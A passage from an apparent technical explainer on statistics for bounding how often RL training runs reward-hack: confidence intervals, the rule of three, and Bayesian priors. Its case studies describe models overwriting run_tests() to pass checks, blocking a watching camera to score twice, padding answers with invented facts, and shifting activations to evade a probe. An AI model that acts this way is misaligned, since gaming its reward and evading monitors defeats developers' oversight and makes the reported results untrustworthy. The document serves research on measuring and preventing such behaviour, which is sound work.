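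This is a quadratic inequality in p, and solving it gives

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4).

With k = 0 the square root no longer vanishes, so the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²).

The **Agresti-Coull** interval is a shortcut to nearly the same result. It adds two hacked and two clean runs to the data and then applies the Wald formula, with p̃ = (k + 2)/(n + 4):

p̃ ± z √(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + 4)).

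The **Jeffreys** interval is Bayesian and extends from B(0.025; k + ½, n − k + ½) to B(0.975; k + ½, n − k + ½). The usual version sets the lower limit to 0 when k = 0 and the upper limit to 1 when k = n.

The **mid-p** interval follows Clopper-Pearson but counts only half the probability of the observed result:

P(K > k | p = L) + ½ P(K = k | p = L) = 0.025,
P(K < k | p = U) + ½ P(K = k | p = U) = 0.025.

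The same two exceptions apply at k = 0 and k = n.

The table gives 95% intervals for up to half of the runs hacking.

| Hacked runs | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0–0.71 | 0–0.56 | 0–0.54 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.008–0.91 | 0.06–0.79 | 0.04–0.82 |
| 0 of 5 | 0–0.52 | 0–0.43 | 0–0.38 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.005–0.72 | 0.04–0.62 | 0.02–0.63 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05–0.85 | 0.12–0.77 | 0.09–0.79 |
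| 0 of 10 | 0–0.31 | 0–0.28 | 0–0.22 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.003–0.45 | 0.02–0.40 | 0.01–0.38 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.03–0.56 | 0.06–0.51 | 0.04–0.50 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.11–0.60 | 0.09–0.61 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.12–0.74 | 0.17–0.69 | 0.15–0.70 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.19–0.81 | 0.24–0.76 | 0.22–0.78 |

For higher counts, the limits are 1 minus those listed for the number of clean runs. If six of ten runs hack, four are clean, so the interval is 0.26 to 0.88 by Clopper-Pearson and 0.31 to 0.83 by Wilson.

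Four of ten runs hacked under one countermeasure tested by Wong and colleagues, which gives a confidence interval for p of about 0.12 to 0.74. Two hacked runs out of five would also be reported as "40% of runs hacked", but the interval would be 0.05 to 0.85. A results table should therefore print the number of hacked runs, k, and the total, n, next to any percentage, so that readers can also compute whichever interval they prefer.

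With three runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for p, the probability that a run starts reward hacking, includes every value between 0.29 and 0.71, however many of the runs hack. Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are narrower, but when one run out of three hacks, they still include nearly every rate from "rarely" to "usually".

### Coverage with five runs

Five runs have six possible outcomes, so you can check the coverage by hand. If p = 0.2, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hacked runs are 32.8%, 41.0%, 20.5%, 5.1%, 0.6% and 0.03%. The Wilson intervals for 0, 1 and 2 hacked runs contain 0.2, but the one for 3 starts at 0.23, so the coverage is the sum of the first three chances, 94.2%. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 3 hacked runs starts at 0.15, which adds the 5.1% and brings its coverage to 99.3%.

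| Method | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 22.5% | 66.6% | 93.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Mid-p | 97.7% | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| Wilson, Agresti-Coull, Jeffreys | 97.7% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The Wald interval does worst at p = 0.05 because all five runs stay clean 77% of the time, and the interval is then the single point 0, which misses 0.05. Clopper-Pearson reaches 100% at p = 0.5 because even the most extreme results, five clean runs or five hacked runs, each have a 3.1% chance. That is above the 2.5% cutoff for each tail, so neither result rules out 0.5.

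Coverage jumps because the intervals have fixed ends. The chances of the six outcomes change smoothly as p increases, but when p passes the end of an interval, that interval's outcome starts or stops counting toward coverage. For example, the Wilson interval for five clean runs ends at 0.4345. Coverage is 98.5% at p = 0.434, where that outcome still counts, and 92.7% at p = 0.435, where it doesn't. The difference is the chance of five clean runs, about 5.8%.

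No formula can remove these jumps in coverage without adding randomness. With few runs, the jumps can be very large. Cameron illustrates this with a rule for three observations that sets the lower limit a little more than 2/15 below the observed share and the upper limit a little more than 1/5 above it. When the true probability p is 1/5, the intervals for 0 and 1 successes both just reach it, and coverage is 89.6%. When p is 1/3, only the interval for 1 success contains it, and coverage is 44.4%.

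With five runs, the Wilson interval's coverage is lowest, at 83%, when the true probability of hacking, p, is just below 0.036. The interval for one hacked run then starts just above p, so the interval contains p only when all five runs are clean. The Jeffreys interval's coverage is lowest, at 89%, when p is just below 0.023.

### The dispute over guaranteed coverage

Coverage cannot equal 95% at every p, so the analyst has to choose between coverage of at least 95% everywhere and coverage that averages about 95%. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% at every p, which is why statisticians call it exact, but its intervals are wider and its coverage is usually well above 95%. Brown and colleagues accept coverage below 95% at some values of p to get shorter intervals with about the right coverage on average. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples and Agresti-Coull for larger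 ones.

Averages over all values of p show the size of the trade. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, tabulated the performance of each method for samples of eight. Their figures imply the following averages for 95% intervals:

| Method, n = 8 | Average coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 0.56 |
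| Mid-p | 97.1% | 0.51 |
| Agresti-Coull | 96.5% | 0.50 |
| Wilson | 95.4% | 0.47 |
| Jeffreys | 95.4% | 0.47 |
| Wald | 73.4% | 0.43 |

Cameron objects to Clopper-Pearson for two reasons that also apply to expensive training runs. First, an interval that is wider than necessary makes the experiment's findings look less precise than they are, which wastes part of the money spent on it. Second, coverage is usually worst at values of p close to 0 or 1, which may not interest the experimenter, and guaranteeing coverage even there makes the intervals too wide everywhere else.

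One argument for guaranteeing at least 95% coverage is that a method whose coverage sometimes falls lower does not, strictly speaking, produce 95% confidence intervals. Garthwaite and colleagues make this argument and add that "close to 95%" is too vague to decide which method is best. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, adds that most statistical models give only approximate guarantees because the models themselves are approximations, whereas a count of independent yes-or-no outcomes can follow the binomial distribution exactly. Undercoverage can also persist in large samples. Thulin found that, even with 250 observations, the minimum coverage over values of p from 0.01 to 0.99 was about 88% for the Jeffreys interval and 93% for the Wilson interval.

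Thulin's point about the model applies only partly to training runs. Fresh seeds make the runs independent, but the guarantee covers the rate at which runs are labelled "hacked", not the rate at which they hack. In the earlier example of an imperfect detector, p was 0.6 but the detector labelled runs "hacked" with probability 0.5. A Clopper-Pearson interval would contain 0.5 at least 95% of the time, with no such guarantee for 0.6. Anyone who wants the guarantee to apply to p should first work on making the labels more accurate.

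Garthwaite and colleagues also propose, as a compromise, that the coverage of each limit should reach its nominal level when averaged over the values of p between any two neighbouring jumps. An interval that meets this condition is "locally correct". Its coverage may be too low at a single value of p if it is high enough at nearby values to compensate. The mid-p interval meets the condition at the usual confidence levels, but the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals do not. The paper also constructs the locally correct interval with the shortest average width. For six hacked runs out of ten, this interval runs from 0.30 to 0.85, slightly shorter than the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.26 to 0.88.

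### What exactness costs

Thulin found that the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the nominal coverage, is wider than the Wilson, Agresti-Coull or Jeffreys interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of p and the confidence level. This large-sample approximation overstates the difference for a handful of runs. In the tables of Garthwaite and colleagues, Clopper-Pearson is wider than Jeffreys by an average of 0.019 at n = 50, where 1/n is 0.020, but by 0.089 at n = 8, where 1/n is 0.125.

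To reach an expected width of 0.05, Clopper-Pearson needs about 40 more observations than Jeffreys, for any p between 0.05 and 0.95. Thulin's formula gives roughly 2/d extra observations for an expected width d. At a width of 0.5, which is more realistic for a small project, that is about four extra runs. A direct calculation for p = 0.5 also gives a difference of four, with 16 runs for Clopper-Pearson and 12 for Jeffreys.

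Rare events require even more observations. McGrath and Burke found that estimating a p of 0.1 to within 0.04 takes about 220 observations with the Wilson interval and 300 with Clopper-Pearson. Neither number of training runs is feasible, so the choice of interval hardly matters if the aim is to measure a small p precisely.

Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, keeps the Clopper-Pearson construction but lowers the nominal confidence level until the average coverage is 95%. This gives up the guarantee of at least 95% coverage for every p. If all values of p carry equal weight in the average, the nominal level is 82.3% for five runs and 87.2% for ten. When one run out of five reward hacks, the interval is then 0.02 to 0.60 instead of 0.005 to 0.72.

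The average can also put more weight on values of p that the experimenter expects. When p was near 0 or 1, Thulin's adjusted intervals had better coverage and a shorter expected width than Wilson and Jeffreys, but he found Wilson preferable near 0.5. The adjustment could therefore suit reward hacking, where an unprotected recipe may hack in every run and a protected one in almost none, but coverage can be poor at values of p that received little weight, and a new countermeasure may well have a p of 0.4. With five runs and equal weights, the guaranteed minimum coverage across all p is 82.3%. The analyst must also choose the weights before seeing k, because otherwise they could be picked to shorten an inconveniently wide interval.

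### Choosing an interval for the claim

For a description, such as a chart of hack probabilities across many recipes, it is better to use intervals that achieve their stated coverage on average. Dembinski and Schmelling (2021), in *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments*, give the example of efficiencies measured in many bins. Readers judge a theoretical curve by how many of the intervals it passes through, which works only if the intervals miss at the expected rate. Deng and colleagues' dataset covers 33 recipes, so with an average coverage of 95%, one or two of the intervals should miss their true value. Clopper-Pearson intervals from about ten runs each would miss fewer than one on average, so a model inconsistent with two of them would be more suspect than it appeared. Wilson intervals are convenient here because they can be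 computed with a pocket calculator.

A safety claim is different because a developer makes it once, about one recipe, and cannot count on errors averaging out over other recipes. Clopper-Pearson is the right method for a claim such as "the probability that this recipe hacks is below 0.5", because its coverage is at least the stated level whatever p is.

The direction of the error matters here too. Wilson's coverage falls to 83% just below p = 0.036 because every experiment with at least one hacked run gives an interval entirely above the true value. These misses overstate the danger, so they don't undermine a safety claim. Misses just above p = 0.4345 are harmful because they understate the danger. Five clean runs occur there 5.8% of the time, and each time the Wilson interval puts p at no more than 0.43. The upper limit of a 95% interval should be too low at most 2.5% of the time.

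### One-sided bounds

If only one direction matters, the analyst can put the whole 5% risk of error there. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is then the solution of

P(K ≤ k | p = U) = 0.05.

For one hacked run out of ten, the one-sided upper limit is 0.39, compared with 0.45 for the two-sided interval. The developer can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.39, but can't say how small it could be. A one-sided lower limit can support a warning in the same way. If six of ten runs hack, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.30.

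A one-sided bound is valid only if the analyst chose its direction before seeing the results. Someone who reports a 95% upper bound when few runs hack and a 95% lower bound when many do can be wrong 5% of the time in each direction, or up to 10% overall. A two-sided interval is the right choice when an experiment is meant to find out what a recipe does and no claim was fixed in advance.

Methods that work well for two-sided intervals may do badly for one-sided bounds. Thulin left the one-sided Wald and Wilson bounds out of his comparison because they performed very poorly. In the two-sided Wilson interval, the upper limit misses p less often than it should at some values of p, which partly offsets a lower limit that misses too often. A one-sided bound has no second limit to offset its errors. For example, one hacked run out of ten gives a one-sided 95% Wilson upper bound of 0.348. If p is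 really 0.35, ten runs will include at most one hacked run 8.6% of the time, and the bound will be too low in all of those cases. The Clopper-Pearson bound is too low at most 5% of the time, and in large samples it is only about 1/(2n) further from p than the good approximate bounds are.

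## What follows when no run hacked

When none of n runs hacks, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound reduces to a short formula. If each run hacks with probability p, the chance that all n stay clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound U is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With five clean runs, U is 45%, because a recipe that hacks in 45% of its runs would still produce five clean runs one time in twenty. Ten clean runs lower U to 26%, compared with 31% for the upper end of the two-sided interval.

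More clean runs reduce the upper bound on p, the probability that a run hacks, but never bring it to zero. Concluding that a recipe never hacks would require a Bayesian prior that gives some weight to p = 0.

### The rule of three

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so

U ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* illustrates it with a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude that the chance of a typo on any page is probably below 15%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were claiming no deaths or complications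 from keyhole operations, but only for samples of more than 30, because the approximation is worse for smaller ones.

| Clean runs | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |

The shortcut always gives a higher bound than the exact formula, so it never makes a recipe look safer than the exact formula does. But after three clean runs it excludes nothing, while the exact formula excludes every p above 63%. There is no reason to use the shortcut with ten runs or fewer. For a different confidence level, the 0.05 in the exact formula becomes one minus that level. Ten clean runs give a bound of 21% at 90% confidence and 37% at 99%.

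Researchers often omit the bound. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that clinical studies finding no adverse events commonly report no interval.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean runs that a claim requires:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| To rule out p above | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 25% | 11 |
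| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Medical studies may be able to reach such numbers. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards and, in six months, sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. That puts an upper bound of 3% on the risk. Such numbers are harder to reach with training runs, which take a lot of computing. A run in the experiments of Wong and colleagues took 8 to 12 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip, so 29 runs would take about 230 to 350 hours and 299 runs about 2,400 to 3,600.

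All of those runs must also finish without hacking. If p is really 5%, the chance that 29 runs produce no hack is only 23%, so an experiment of that size would usually fail to show that p is below 10%.

The bound is not an estimate of p. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire in later predictions and decisions. Suppose one recipe hacked in none of three runs and another hacked in five of ten. A developer who compared the first recipe's bound of 63% with the second's observed rate of 50% would choose the second, even though it is the only one that has hacked.

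### Assumptions behind the bound

The bound applies only to the recipe the developer tested. In the biography environment of Wong and colleagues, the model earns reward for the detail, correctness and quality of a short biography. When the three scores had equal weight, training raised average correctness from 0.23 to 0.49. When the researchers doubled the weight on detail and kept the same prompts, the average after training was only 0.11, because the models padded their answers with invented facts. Clean runs with equal weights would therefore not have bounded p for the recipe with the doubled weight.

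The bound also applies only to the tested horizon. Clean runs of 200 steps bound p(200), but p(400) could be much higher. A reader commenting on *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* raises a similar problem with the proofreading example, which is that clean pages in the early chapters are a poor guide to the rest if an editor worked harder on those chapters.

The planned length can even change what happens in the first 200 steps. Wong and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, along a cosine curve over each run. If such a curve ends at zero, a run planned for 200 steps has almost stopped learning by step 200, while a run planned for 400 still has about half its peak learning rate. For one recipe, they extended their runs on the easy problem set from 400 to 800 steps. Hack rates barely changed, which supports using the 400-step result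 for that recipe.

Independence matters because related runs can all be clean for the same reason, such as a shared data order. Suppose half of all data orders never lead to hacking and the other half lead to it in 50% of runs. Ten runs that share one order would all stay clean 50% of the time, compared with 5.6% for ten runs with different orders.

Reusing seeds can also hide problems. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three hacked runs, then penalized whatever the probe flagged in later runs. When they repeated the three original seeds, no run hacked and the model's activations did not shift to evade the probe. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations did shift to evade it, about as much as they had shifted under a probe trained on unrelated data.

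The last assumption is that the detector would have noticed a hacked run. If it catches each hacked run with probability s, the chance that a run gets the label "hacked" is at least s × p. The formula bounds that chance, so the bound on p itself is

U / s.

With ten clean runs, the bound rises from 26% to 32% if s = 0.8, and to 52% if s = 0.5. With three clean runs and s = 0.5, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any probability of hacking.

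Developers rarely know s precisely. Wang and colleagues' more elaborate detector found all six hacked runs in their tests. Applying the zero-event formula to its misses gives a miss rate of up to 39%, so s could be as low as 61%. If that detector labelled ten runs clean, p could be as high as 43%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

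### Clean runs that learned too little

A run may also show no hacking because the model has barely learned anything. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) provides an example. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method that limits an agent to planning a few moves ahead and rewards it with the approval of an overseer who looks further ahead. Camera Dropbox is a small grid world in which the agent should deliver an object while a camera watches, but can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice.

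In the original results, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a classifier trained on examples. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

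As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and with longer training it might learn either to do the tasks or to cheat. Most of the settings had only one run, and one run without hacking gives an upper bound of 95% on the probability of hacking.

Two checks help rule out this explanation. First, the clean runs should perform the intended task about as well as runs trained without the loophole. Second, runs of the same length without the countermeasure should hack. On the difficult coding problems of Wong and colleagues, every run without a countermeasure hacked within 400 steps, so if runs with one stayed clean for 400 steps, a short horizon alone could not explain it.

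### Screening: zero of three, then four of ten

One countermeasure in the coding environment, called screening with ground-truth labels, produced three clean runs and later failed. It used the real tests to identify every successful hack and dropped those rollouts from the update. Hacking seemed unlikely to spread because no hack could earn credit.

The December 2025 benchmark tested screening in three runs of 200 steps, and the researchers judged it successful. The three trained models hacked in an average of 0.9% of test answers. Even if one model had produced all of those hacks, its rate would have been only 2.7%, so none of the three runs counted as hacked. In Wong and colleagues' later experiments, hacking broke out in four of ten runs of 400 steps.

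These results are consistent. Three clean runs give an upper bound of 63% on p, so p could still have been 0.4. If it was 0.4 in both experiments, three runs would all stay clean 22% of the time. The horizon had also doubled, so p(200) may have been lower than 0.4. If it was only 0.2, three clean runs had a 51% chance. Counting how many of the four hacked runs had started hacking by step 200 would help to separate luck from the effect of the longer horizon.

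Screening failed because it left in correct solutions that also overwrote run_tests(). These did not count as hacks, so they earned the full reward. If such a solution was the only rewarded answer in its group, it had the same large advantage as a lone hack, and the update made the overwriting more likely along with the solution. The model could therefore learn to overwrite tests without ever being rewarded for a hack, and on problems it couldn't solve, the overwriting produced hacks. Dropping a hack from training also gives the model no signal to avoid it, whereas a penalty would.

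In the December runs, attempts to overwrite the tests increased during training while the screening removed the successful hacks. The increase was already a warning sign, but the count of zero out of three did not reflect it.

### Whether rollouts can tighten the bound

Ten runs of 400 steps contain about a million rollouts. If none of those rollouts was a hack and they were independent, the rule of three would put the hack rate per rollout below about three in a million. That figure cannot replace the 26% bound on p, which applies to runs.

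If the hack rate stays constant until the first hack, it gives an upper bound on p. When each rollout is a hack with probability h, a run of N rollouts has at most an hN chance of containing any hack. A run that never samples a hack cannot start hacking, so p is at most hN. With 400 steps of 256 rollouts, N is 102,400, and showing that p is below 1% requires an h below about one in ten million. By the rule of three, that takes about 30 million rollouts without a hack. About 293 complete runs produce that many, so direct sampling needs about as many rollouts as training 299 runs, although it doesn't require the training updates.

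The assumption that h is constant is also doubtful, because under screening the model became more likely to hack even though hacks earned no credit. The bound is useless unless hacks are especially rare. At the starting rate of 0.09% in the coding environment, hN is about 92, yet 40% of the runs on easy problems stayed clean.

EleutherAI tried to measure very small hack rates with fewer samples by using importance sampling. This method deliberately produces the rare event more often, then corrects for having done so. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits and had it write out its reasoning. They gave the original model the first few words of that reasoning and let it finish the answer. If Q(y) is the probability that the copy writes an opening y, and P(y) the probability that the original model does, the estimate from m answers is

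h ≈ (1/m) × Σ E(i) × P(y(i)) / Q(y(i)),

where E(i) is 1 if answer i contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. An exploit after an opening that the copy writes 10,000 times as often as the original model therefore counts as only 1/10,000 of an exploit.

They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while training it to exploit flawed checks on coding problems. For comparison, they sampled ordinary answers and counted the exploits directly.

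| Checkpoint | Importance sampling | Direct count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

At the first checkpoint, the importance sampling estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The direct count rests on only two exploits in about 10,000 answers, but chance could not explain so large a gap. For a run of 102,400 rollouts, the estimate implies about 0.0003 hacks, while the direct count implies about 30. A developer relying on the estimate would have concluded that hacking was practically impossible.

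In theory, the method is unbiased only if the openings cover the usual ways the model arrives at an exploit. Here the openings mostly led the model to think about cheating from the start, but early in training most exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits had no exploit-related words in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44 this share had fallen to 17%, and the estimates were much more accurate. EleutherAI concludes that the method can't certify that a run is unlikely to produce reward hacking. Even an accurate estimate would cover only the kinds of exploit the researchers had thought to look for.

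The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Measured over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit type later exceeded a 10% hack rate from the ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, which made the task much easier than predicting the outcome of a real run. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from given examples, instead of reinforcement learning. The result therefore does not show whether the trend could predict which of two runs of the same recipe will hack.

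## Bayesian estimates and the choice of prior

A developer who has trained five clean runs and is about to launch one large run of the same recipe needs to know how likely that run is to hack. The observed rate of 0% is too optimistic, and the 95% upper bound of 45% is a limit on p rather than a prediction. Bayesian analysis gives a single probability for the next run, but the developer has to supply a starting assumption about p, and with five runs that assumption can matter more than the data.

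### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian analysis describes uncertainty about p with a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the runs, and the posterior is the distribution after them. The likelihood is the chance of the observed result at each value of p. Bayes' theorem connects them:

posterior(p) ∝ likelihood(p) × prior(p).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst must still divide the right-hand side by its total area to get probabilities that add up to one.

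With k hacked runs out of n, the likelihood is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1).

This is the density of Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The update therefore just adds the number of hacked runs to a and the number of clean runs to b. The prior acts like a + b imaginary earlier runs, called pseudo-runs, of which a hacked and b were clean.

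A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Anyone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that p lies in that range, which a confidence interval doesn't allow.

### The chance that the next run hacks

If p were known, the next run would hack with probability p. Since it is not, the analyst averages p over the posterior:

P(next run hacks) = ∫ p × posterior(p) dp = (a + k) / (a + b + n).

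This predictive probability is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed rate, k/n. The weights are proportional to the number of pseudo-runs, a + b, and the number of real runs, n. A Beta(1, 9) prior has ten pseudo-runs, so with five real runs the prior mean gets two-thirds of the weight.

Predictions for several runs need the whole posterior, because all the runs share the same unknown p. After five clean runs, a uniform prior gives each of the next two runs a 14% chance of hacking. The chance that both hack is 3.6%, whereas squaring 14% would give 2.0%.

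### Zero or one hack in five runs

The table gives the predictive probability and the value that p stays below with 95% posterior probability.

| Prior | Pseudo-runs (hacked, clean) | 0 of 5: next run | 0 of 5: upper limit | 1 of 5: next run | 1 of 5: upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1, 1 | 14% | 39% | 29% | 58% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | ½, ½ | 8% | 31% | 25% | 56% |
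| Neutral, Beta(⅓, ⅓) | ⅓, ⅓ | 6% | 25% | 24% | 55% |
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0, 0 | undefined | undefined | 20% | 53% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 1, 9 | 7% | 19% | 13% | 30% |
| Even odds that p = 0, otherwise uniform | – | 2% | 16% | 29% | 58% |

Under the uniform prior, every value of p is equally plausible. Its upper limit after five clean runs equals the exact confidence bound for six clean runs, because the prior adds one clean pseudo-run. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. Beta(1, 9) represents a belief that about one run in ten hacks.

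Haldane's prior adds no pseudo-runs, so its posterior mean is exactly k/n. But the prior's density, 1/(p(1 − p)), rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite. The posterior is a proper distribution only if at least one run hacked and at least one was clean. If every run was clean, the area under the posterior is still infinite near p = 0, so we can't calculate probabilities from it. The same happens near p = 1 if every run hacked.

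Neutral priors address a different objection to the usual defaults, which Kerman (2011) raises in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*. After one hack in five runs, someone without strong views might think p about equally likely to be above or below 20%. The posterior probability that p exceeds 20% is 66% under the uniform prior, 55% under Jeffreys and 41% under Haldane. Under the neutral prior, Beta(⅓, ⅓), it is between 50% and 51%. With this prior, the probability that p exceeds the observed rate stays that close to 50% at every sample size, as long as at least one run hacked and at least one did not.

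### Why no prior is uninformative here

Even the neutral prior loses this property when no hacks are observed, because p cannot lie below an observed rate of zero. Kerman points out that a count of zero contains no evidence that p differs from zero, so any such evidence has to come from the prior.

Statisticians nonetheless call several of these priors non-informative. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) lists Beta(1, 1), Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(0.001, 0.001) as possible non-informative choices. After five clean runs, these priors give a 14%, 8% and 0.02% chance that the next run hacks, and the last estimate is about 700 times smaller than the first. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* explains why. As *a* shrinks, Beta(*a*, *a*) concentrates near 0 and 1, and a clean result eliminates the part near 1, which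 leaves almost all the probability close to 0.

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give very different upper limits when no run hacks, which is the result that developers of a countermeasure hope for. With one hack in five runs, the limits differ by only two percentage points. Cameron treats the two priors as interchangeable, but he was comparing how often their intervals cover the true value across many possible counts.

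*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) favours the uniform prior among the non-informative candidates. It finds that the uniform prior agrees with the rule of three, while most of its common rivals do not. Kerman replies that the uniform prior looks cautious only because it pulls estimates towards 50%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to all symmetric priors because they give half their probability to values above 50%. That is absurd for the side effects of a drug, but much less so for reward hacking, since every run of Wong and colleagues' unprotected recipe hacked on hard problems. A uniform prior is a defensible description of ignorance about a recipe with a known loophole and an untested countermeasure.

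### A recipe that cannot hack

All the beta priors in the table assume that hacking is possible. A developer may instead believe that the recipe might have no loophole within the model's reach, and so give some probability w to p being exactly zero. After n clean runs, that probability becomes

P(p = 0 | n clean) = w / (w + (1 − w) × M),

where M is the average chance of n clean runs if the recipe can hack. With a uniform prior over the other values, M is 1/(n + 1). Even odds and five clean runs give 6/7, or 86%. The remaining 1/7, multiplied by the 1/7 chance that the uniform prior gives for the next run, makes 2%. If the next run did hack, p could not be zero, and the prediction for the run after it would rise to 25%.

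The assumption matters even more to someone planning many runs. The chance that the next ten runs are all clean is 38% under the uniform prior and 91% under a prior with even odds on p = 0. Under the second prior, the chance that all future runs are clean never falls below 86%, however many there are.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) make a similar claim about safety-critical software in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. They argue that evidence about how a program was made and checked can justify assigning a probability that it contains no faults. Such evidence might be a series of similar products without known faults, or a verification method that catches nearly all faults. They concede that neither kind of evidence gives certainty, because long service without failures cannot show that an older product was fault-free.

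To argue well that p = 0 for a training recipe, one would need to identify what makes the exploit impossible. For example, the real tests might run on a separate machine the model's code cannot reach. This removes one loophole, but the argument must also cover loopholes nobody has noticed. Deng and colleagues doubt that developers can find and fix every loophole in advance as environments become more complex.

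When a loophole is known to exist and exploiting it raises reward, there is little reason to put any prior probability on p = 0. Some runs may never exploit it, as 40% did not on Wong and colleagues' easy problems. But the other 60% exploited it under the same recipe, so p was well above zero.

The screening countermeasure shows how this prior can mislead. It removed every successful hack from the updates, so an analyst might reasonably have assigned a 50% probability that hacking could not spread. After the three clean runs, the analyst would have estimated a 4% chance of hacking in the next run, compared with 20% under a uniform prior. However, hacking appeared in four of the ten later runs, which were longer.

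The rest of the prior also matters, and Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a pessimistic prior can lead to an optimistic posterior. Suppose the developer gives even odds to p = 0 and assumes that any recipe with a reachable loophole hacks in 90% of runs. The chance of hacking in the first run is then 45%. But three clean runs would be so unlikely for a recipe that can hack that, after seeing them, the developer would put the probability that the recipe can hack at only 0.1%. If the developer had instead assumed that such recipes hack in 40% of runs, that probability would still be 18%.

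They also show that, for any fixed w, the least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability on one value of p. With even odds and five clean runs, that value is about 21%, and the chance that the next run hacks is 4.9%. A developer who uses this worst case has to justify only the even odds and doesn't need to specify the rest of the prior.

### The dispute over priors

Critics object that the prior determines the estimate when data are scarce, and that developers have a stake in the result. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* advises against basing priors on personal opinion in submissions to regulators, because such priors are subjective and controversial. Experts do not necessarily choose better priors. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as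 weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Few developers have seen enough repeated runs of enough training recipes to learn this way. Guidance from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization says that analysts tend to understate their uncertainty and make priors too informative.

Defenders reply that ignoring prior knowledge is also a mistake. *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell* (2008) compares a musician who identifies the composer of ten pieces out of ten with a drunk who correctly predicts ten coin tosses. The data are identical, but hardly anyone would trust both claims equally. Five clean runs likewise mean different things for a recipe with a planted loophole and one whose answers a proof checker verifies. The article also describes Cromwell's rule, which warns against prior probabilities of exactly zero because no evidence can raise them. A developer who is certain that p = 0 could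 not revise that estimate even after seeing a run hack its reward.

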